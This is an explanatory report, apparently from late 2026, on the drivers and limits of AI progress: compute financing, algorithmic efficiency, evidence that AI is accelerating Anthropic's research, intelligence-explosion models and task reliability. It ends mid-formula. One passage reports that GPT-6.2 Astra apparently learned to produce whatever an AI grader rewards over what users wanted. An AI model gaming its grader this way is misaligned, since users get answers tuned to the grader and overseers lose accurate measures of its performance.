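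A shortage of text had not stopped progress by late 2026, since OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling faster than in previous years. But that loss is measured on code, which is the easiest kind of text to generate and check automatically. The shortage could be more serious for subjects where human writing is scarce and model output is hard to check.

### The loop from revenue to compute

Investors supply capital because revenue is growing, and that capital pays for chips and data centres. Developers use these to build better models and serve more customers, which increases revenue again. The loop depends on outside money. Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI cites.

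The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic then grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

Lenders were willing to pay for equipment before the revenue existed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A separate company borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, has agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that protected debt pays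 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion pays 8.5% because it has no such protection and would be repaid after the rest. In August Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

The companies that build most of the data centres have less money to spare than before. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's estimate of AI capital spending for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. This spending has been growing 70% a year across Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, while their operating cash flow has been growing 23%, so Epoch AI expected spending to exceed cash flow in the third quarter. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash* adds that Alphabet had already raised $85 billion by selling shares and Amazon had sold bonds.

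Raising money in this way became harder in the autumn. The Nasdaq index fell 5.5% on 5 November, as The Next Web reported, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. A fall in share prices doesn't cancel orders that companies have already financed, so the effect on compute would come later. Anthropic's lenders, for example, release their money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, mostly by the summer of 2027. If the five companies could get no outside money and their spending could grow only as fast as their cash flow, at 23% a year, new computing capacity would grow about 1.8-fold a year (1.23 × 1.49) instead of 2.5-fold.

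OpenAI depends even more on investors' confidence. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. An earlier figure of $70 billion counted partners' sales in full, so the lower figure does not mean revenue fell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, as much as it now earns in a year. Tripling that again would cost $150 billion, and if revenue stayed flat, investors would have to supply at least $100 billion for compute alone. If they refused and OpenAI kept spending $50 billion a year, its compute would grow about 1.5-fold in a year instead of 4.5-fold. The effect on the whole industry would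 be smaller, because other developers are short of chips and would probably rent what OpenAI gave up.

### What remains if spending stops rising

If a developer's spending on training stopped rising, better hardware would still multiply its training compute by 1.49 each year. Compute would double about every 21 months instead of every five.

The world's stock of AI chips would grow faster than that at first, because companies keep most of their old chips when they buy new ones. The table assumes that annual spending on chips has been growing 70% a year, that hardware improves at the recent rate, and that no chips wear out. The stock in year 0 is 1.

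| Year | Stock if spending keeps growing 70% a year | Stock if spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 41 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 104 | 12.7 |

Even if spending fell by half in the first year, the stock would grow by 45%.

Better methods would add to this, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that they improve efficiency about threefold a year. For a developer with a flat training budget, effective compute would then grow about 4.5-fold a year, down from 15.6-fold. If the Epoch Capabilities Index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the best score would gain 7 or 8 points a year instead of 14, which would be a clear slowdown but far from a plateau. The estimate could be too optimistic, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods.

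Growth in AI spending will probably have to slow within a few years. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, continuing to quadruple their compute each year would require total spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Three years of growth at that rate would bring it to about $19 trillion a year, or more than 15% of world output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

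### Deliberate limits

Developers and governments can also slow AI on purpose. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably it acts as intended). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff off capabilities work. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

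The AI Futures Project modelled the effect on AI progress and got a much smaller number, a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Six weeks could matter a great deal for Anthropic's position among its competitors but hardly change when those capabilities arrive, because research continues and more chips arrive in the meantime. If compute grows fivefold a year, a run that starts six weeks later can use about 20% more compute.

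Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The delays would add up because the rule would apply to each new model. In estimating the effect of the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

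| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, or a pause in that research while the United States seeks an agreement with China. An enforced cap could stop the growth of research compute even while chips and money remained plentiful. In July, 1,386 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such limits. They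 say these tools do not yet exist.

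## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up

As long as researchers keep finding better methods, AI can keep improving even when chips and money are short. Researchers measure methods by their algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Algorithmic progress is growth in this efficiency.

Estimates of how fast algorithms become more efficient differ widely. According to Genewein and colleagues, the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, mostly through many small changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a 700-fold fall since 2019 in the training needed to match the language model GPT-2, which works out to about 2.5-fold a year. It also cites an estimate of 3.5-fold a year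 for all stages of training, and Genewein and colleagues cite one of sixfold across many benchmarks. Over five years, the lowest rate would make algorithms about 100 times as efficient, and the highest nearly 8,000 times.

A single improvement is usually small. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut the training time of language models by 1%. Tripling efficiency in a year would take about 110 improvements of that size.

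Many gains also appear only in large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that pretraining efficiency grew about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading models. Over five years, those rates compound to 8-fold and 98-fold. Researchers therefore need large experiments as well as good ideas, because those limited to small runs would miss most of the improvement.

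### Why steady progress needs more and more research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) documented that in most industries, progress has stayed steady only because the number of researchers kept growing. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. People find the easier improvements first, so later ones take more work.

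Economists describe this with a short formula, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

growth rate of A = c × R<sup>x</sup> × A<sup>−y</sup>

A is algorithmic efficiency. R is research effort, which combines human work, AI work and the compute used for experiments. The exponent x measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and is usually below 1 because larger teams duplicate some of their work. The exponent y measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. If y is 0.5, for example, the same effort produces progress half as fast once algorithms are four times as efficient.

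Progress stays steady only if R<sup>x</sup> grows as fast as A<sup>y</sup>. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort (R) and efficiency (A) have both roughly tripled each year, which would make x and y about equal. The estimate is rough because developers do not publish what they spend on each part of their research.

If it is right, progress would slow quickly once research effort stopped growing. Suppose x and y are both 1 and efficiency has been tripling every year. With constant effort, efficiency would rise by a factor of 2.1 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.2 in the fifth. After five years, algorithms would be 6.5 times as efficient, instead of 243 times. A developer with a flat training budget would need to keep increasing its research effort to keep tripling its efficiency every year.

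### What happens when AI does the research

AI could supply that growth. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more copies of a model, so if AI could do everything that a researcher does, doubling efficiency would double the number of researchers. R would then rise in proportion to A, and the formula would become:

growth rate of A = constant × A<sup>x−y</sup>

If x is larger than y, each gain takes less time than the last. If y is larger, each gain takes longer, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12.

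| Exponents | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 0.7 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| x = y | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| x = 0.7, y = 1 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

In the first row, the waits shrink by the same factor each time, so even an endless series of them adds up to only 64 months, after which efficiency would be infinite. That can't happen in practice, and Genewein and colleagues expect practical limits to bend the curve into an S-shape long before then. A few years on the steep part of the curve could still take AI far beyond its current level, which people call an intelligence explosion. In the last row, progress slows but doesn't plateau, and efficiency still grows 32-fold in about eight years.

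AI does not yet do all of the research, and current models are weak at judging which experiments are worth running. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity. By their estimate, adding one point to the Epoch Capabilities Index takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, if training compute stays the same. If research effort must grow at the same rate as algorithmic efficiency to maintain the pace of progress, it must also rise by about 15% per point. If an extra point of capability raises research productivity by more than that, progress gets faster without any extra staff or chips, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest an increase of about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, which is below the 15% threshold, though the figure has been rising.

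AI also helps more with some parts of the work than with others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test the company runs regularly, in which Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. But if two parts of a training run each use half the compute and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts, surging until the improved part hardly matters and then depending on the part that AI cannot improve. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for instance, no one can make it more than twice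 as fast on that chip.

### When ideas have to wait for chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use compute. Whether a shortage of experiment compute would stop the feedback depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, a number for how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula for this. If both inputs have equal weight and e is the elasticity, it is:

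research effort = (½ × labour<sup>s</sup> + ½ × compute<sup>s</sup>)<sup>1/s</sup>, where s = (e − 1)/e

(When e is exactly 1, research effort is the square root of the product of labour and compute.) The table shows how much research effort would increase if AI multiplied the labour while experiment compute stayed the same.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
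|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. With any elasticity below 1, progress that depended on better algorithms alone would run away only if y were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and equal weights, runaway progress would require x to be more than twice y. Above 1, x only has to be larger than y, as in the original condition.

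Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If developers responded by buying far more compute per employee, that would suggest that one could replace the other. Using each developer's total compute, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58. But models also grew, so an experiment close to full size needed more compute each year. When they instead used the number of such experiments a developer could run, the estimate dropped to about zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

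The data are too poor to decide between the two estimates. For example, Whitfill and Wu assumed that each developer used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The finding that many gains appear only at large scale is a reason to give more weight to the estimate near zero, because it suggests that small experiments are a poor substitute for large ones.

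### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, where AI may already be speeding up research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment except free tokens.

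In conclusions published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was able to include unreleased models, which raised the estimate. An earlier estimate without the newest ones was about 1.7, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

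The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the test tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The public scores are therefore good evidence of some acceleration, but weak evidence that the rate has doubled.

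METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though staff saw early signs that this might change.

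Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. People who saw the evidence disagreed about it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what it meant. The METR team was not unanimous about the doubling either.

The finding still surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a document published in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its progress, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it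 plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up of labour

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. Cotra (2026) works out how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

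Progress has two sources, better algorithms and training compute, and training compute did not grow any faster. If each used to provide half of the progress, doubling the total requires algorithms to provide three halves, which is three times as much as before. If algorithms used to provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives this range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. With algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year and training compute fivefold, algorithms would have provided only about 40% of the progress and would need to improve 3.5 times as fast.

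Labour is in turn only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that their elasticity of substitution is 1, so research effort is proportional to the square root of labour. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. This estimate depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, it would take 2.7 to 4.8 times as much labour, and with an exponent of 0.3, it would take 10 to 39 times as much.

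Finally, faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The number of human researchers grows at about its old rate, so AI has to provide an ever larger boost to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary speed-up is about tenfold, but stresses that it could be much more or much less.

This last adjustment may be too small, according to a rough check with the growth formula. Suppose that x and y are both 1, that efficiency used to triple every year, and that the faster pace has lasted six months. If algorithms improved at twice the old rate, they are now 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been. Research effort must then be 3.5 times as high as on the old trend, and labour 12 times as high. If algorithms improved at three times the old rate, labour would have to be 81 times as high. Nobody at Anthropic reports an increase close to that.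 So if the upper end of Cotra's range is right, either the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly than the historical estimate implies, or something besides labour contributed to the faster pace.

"Speed-up" also has a demanding meaning here, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration means that AI helps the company as much as if its employees did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Hiring four times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

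Employees' own estimates agree with Cotra's number, but they are weak evidence. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. In a March survey of 130 research employees, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. The typical Anthropic engineer also added 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the increase in code implies a speed-up of more than two, which is consistent with ten but also with three.

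Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Compounding would require AI to have caused the acceleration and the feedback to be strong enough to continue.

### Other causes of the acceleration

nostalgebraist doubts that AI was the cause, and attributes the acceleration to the same one-time boost from large-scale RL that OpenAI had received in 2024. Coding agents were too weak at that time to explain OpenAI's doubled pace, so Anthropic's need not have a different cause. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the best models in the industry would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they are not.

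METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since the acceleration looks smaller once Anthropic's slower past is no longer the only comparison. So does METR's own view that other factors mattered in late 2025. The account has more trouble with the claim that AI had taken over as the main cause by October 2026, but METR's reasons for that claim are among the redacted parts. A delayed gain from RL should leave Anthropic's scores rising in a roughly straight line, while a strengthening feedback should make the line steeper. The public data allow both. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matched the scores quite well. (The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has a possible explanation without AI too, in the backlog that gw describes.)

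Growth in experiment compute may also explain part of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that it makes sense to give researchers more chips when they have more ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>. If AI multiplied labour and Anthropic increased experiment compute by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect. AI's share of the acceleration would then fall from METR's 80% to 44%.

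This would also greatly change Cotra's result. Cotra squares the speed-up because experiment compute stays on its old trend. If compute had risen as much as labour, a two- to threefold increase in both would have been enough. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how much compute its experiments use. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, notes that if extra compute was expensive to obtain, Anthropic would have added less of it, and more of the speed-up would be due to AI. Anthropic might also have had little reason to add the compute if AI had not produced so many ideas to test. The distinction between AI labour and compute matters more for the future than for the past, because AI labour can grow much faster than the supply of chips.

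Data from OpenAI suggest that chips or ideas may already be limiting its researchers. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) summarises charts that the company published in November. Since July, researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen about tenfold and lines of code per person about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have brought a similar speed-up. Researchers could instead have been running larger or better-chosen experiments, but a bottleneck on experiments would also produce this pattern.

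### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Even if AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic, progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. In September, before METR's assessment, Naam (2026) used Cunningham and colleagues' model to argue in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam expects progress to be very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but thinks developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace and may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

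The shortfall is much larger than the one Cunningham and colleagues found, since raising 9% to 15% would take a feedback only 1.7 times as strong. Cotra's number implies a shortfall between the two. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year. If the whole tenfold speed-up of labour arrived in one year, each point raised labour by about 8%. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, each point raised total research effort by only 4%, about a quarter of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. This check assumes that x and y are equal, and a higher return to research would lower the requirement. But it shows that Cotra could be right about the tenfold speed-up and Naam still right that the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration.

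Naam's argument about the current pace has held up less well. Naam wrote in a heading that there were no signs of acceleration, but five weeks later METR found some at Anthropic. Naam also acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data could change the conclusion.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what the new evidence implies about each stage of the feedback loop in which better models provide more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models.

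Davidson raised his estimate of the first stage a lot, because Anthropic seems to have gained a lot of labour from about two years of progress on the index. He raised his estimate of the last stage only a little, because part of the acceleration may have come from progress being easier than he had thought. Someone who doubts that AI provided the extra labour should raise the last-stage estimate more, because the faster progress still needs an explanation. This doesn't hold if hiring or experiment compute also sped up, as Tadepalli argued ten days later.

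The middle stage changed least. The most extreme bottleneck view looks wrong, because extra labour could not have doubled progress if experiment compute were already a hard limit. In the earlier table, an elasticity of 0.5 allows research effort to double at most, while Cotra's calculation requires it to rise two- to threefold. But Davidson finds it more plausible that compute would stop the acceleration once progress reached several times today's pace, and Anthropic's progress has not been fast enough to test that. He also thinks algorithmic progress might slow a lot if it depends on ever larger training runs and those runs stop growing.

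He concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress, but that it "could still go either way". Even if compute capped the speed-up at several times today's pace, AI would still improve much faster than it does now. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how close the company is to a limit on experiments.

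## What makes some tasks hard for AI

AI does not learn tasks in order of how hard people find them. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as solving extremely hard problems but having great trouble working out what the user wanted. People work out what others want all day without much thought.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar mismatch in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Computers could already play draughts and pass intelligence tests at the level of an adult, but they could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made their brains so good at both that they feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, and it feels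 hard because humans are not very good at it. We therefore can't judge how much computation a task needs by how hard it feels.

The paradox is only a rule of thumb. Recognising objects in photographs is an ancient skill, but neural networks learned it in the 2010s, once researchers had millions of labelled photographs to train them on. People also tend to notice the surprising cases and ignore tasks that are easy or hard for both humans and machines. For current models, a more useful question is whether developers have enough examples or scores to train on. Developers usually lack these when nobody can check the result soon, nobody has written down the necessary knowledge, or a worker has to learn the job over months. Work that must almost never fail and work that needs skilled hands are hard for partly different reasons.

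### Results that nobody can check soon

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. Suppose a developer has 10,000 problems and wants 16 attempts at each. If a program can check the answers, scoring all 160,000 attempts costs almost nothing. An expert who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need about 13 working years. If the task is to choose a research direction or a business strategy, even the expert may not know for years which choices were good.

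Developers can use another AI model as the judge, but the model being trained then learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Mowshowitz thinks this has happened to Astra, which seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. Much ordinary work is also hard to score. Understanding AI points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the finished work is good.

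METR's 2026 tests show the difference between verifiable and open-ended work. In June, METR found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model had solved before, but on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR (2026) later judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because Mythos 5.2 did so well at speeding up the training of a small language model.

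The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also rated philosophical arguments, and did worse than people. But METR described the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Presumably a design can pass that bar and still not be useful.

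*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, partly because some had misread a proposal. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%.

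With so few pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from random guessing, which would do at least as well about 4% of the time. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, and two scored near chance while GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The differences between models are too small to show that judgment got worse, but the results show no sign that general progress improved it.

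The low scores may partly reflect a bias. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 were among the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 used very few tokens and could not search the web.

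Models do much better when they can see results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. To reach the same score as the best human expert, Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less experiment compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. Models can therefore have good research judgment when each experiment returns a number and they can try again, whereas in TASTE they had to judge an idea before anyone had tested it.

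How fast models improve in TasteVal depends on the measure. Measured by compute saved, the best models' advantage has doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores have not risen any faster. This can happen because compute has diminishing returns. If using ten times the compute raises a score only slightly, a model that scores slightly higher can match the gain from using ten times the compute.

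### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. The economist David Autor later used this to explain why computers had not taken over more jobs, since a programmer cannot write instructions for something that nobody can explain. Machine learning removed part of the obstacle. No one can say exactly how to recognise a face, but a network can learn it from pictures. It can't learn anything that isn't in a picture or document, such as which customer always pays late, or why a team gave up on an obvious solution three years ago.

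METR's first time-horizon paper, in 2025, gives an idea of how much this knowledge helps. On a handful of real software problems, skilled contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, because the contractors had to work out how the code was organised and why. If that ratio held more widely, a model that can do work that takes a newcomer 12 hours could do only what an insider does in 40 minutes to 2.4 hours.

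Companies can write down more, record how their employees work, and give agents access to old messages. These methods work well for facts but less well for skills, and much of what companies record is useful only in one workplace. An AI worker would also have to keep learning after it starts the job.

### Learning on the job over months

A new employee may be more trouble than help in the first month and indispensable after a year. An AI agent, by contrast, starts each task with the same abilities as the last, because its model's weights do not change in use. It can keep notes and reread them, and many models can take in about a million tokens at once, roughly the text of eight novels, but reading notes is not enough to master a skill such as negotiation.

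Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. The obvious method is to keep adjusting the weights while the model is in use, but networks that train on new material tend to lose some of what they learned before. The developer would also need separate weights for each customer to keep one company's secrets out of another's answers, and would have to retest the model's safety as it changed.

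Longer reliable work does not seem to require a breakthrough in continual learning, although *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it does and notes that some people place that breakthrough 5 to 20 years away. METR's time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year without continual learning, and the agents that Gusev and Bernal Neira used produced research for weeks with off-the-shelf models. Developers also release new models every few months and can train each one on examples of recent work, which is a slow form of learning on the job. It is unclear whether notes and periodic retraining can replace a year of experience in one workplace, because tests of AI rarely last that long.

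### Very high reliability

An agent that works half the time can be useful if someone checks the results, but payroll, air traffic control and surgery need agents that are far more reliable. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed a simple model of how much more reliable they need to be. The model treats a task as a chain of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time.

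If r is the failure rate per minute, the chance of getting through t minutes is e<sup>−rt</sup>. At the 50% time horizon h, that chance is one half, so r must equal (ln 2)/h. Substituting this gives:

success rate = 2<sup>−t/h</sup>

The horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. The formula also gives the length of task that an agent completes with any other probability p:

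t = h × log₂(1/p)

For p = 0.99, the logarithm is 0.0145, so the 99% horizon is one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. A model with a 12-hour 50% horizon could do only ten-minute tasks with 99% reliability. Multiplying a horizon by 69 takes 6.1 doublings. The table shows how long these take at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and at the older one of seven months.

| Success rate | Horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | Doublings behind | Lag at 3.6 months per doubling | Lag at 7 months per doubling |
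|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 1.6 | 6 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 2.7 | 10 months | 19 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 22 months | 3.6 years |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 2.8 years | 5.5 years |

On this model, if the current pace continues, AI will succeed 99% of the time in a little under two years at a task it can do half the time today. Adding another nine to that success rate, from 99% to 99.9% for example, takes another year each time.

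In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more general formula:

success rate = 2<sup>−(t/h)<sup>k</sup></sup>

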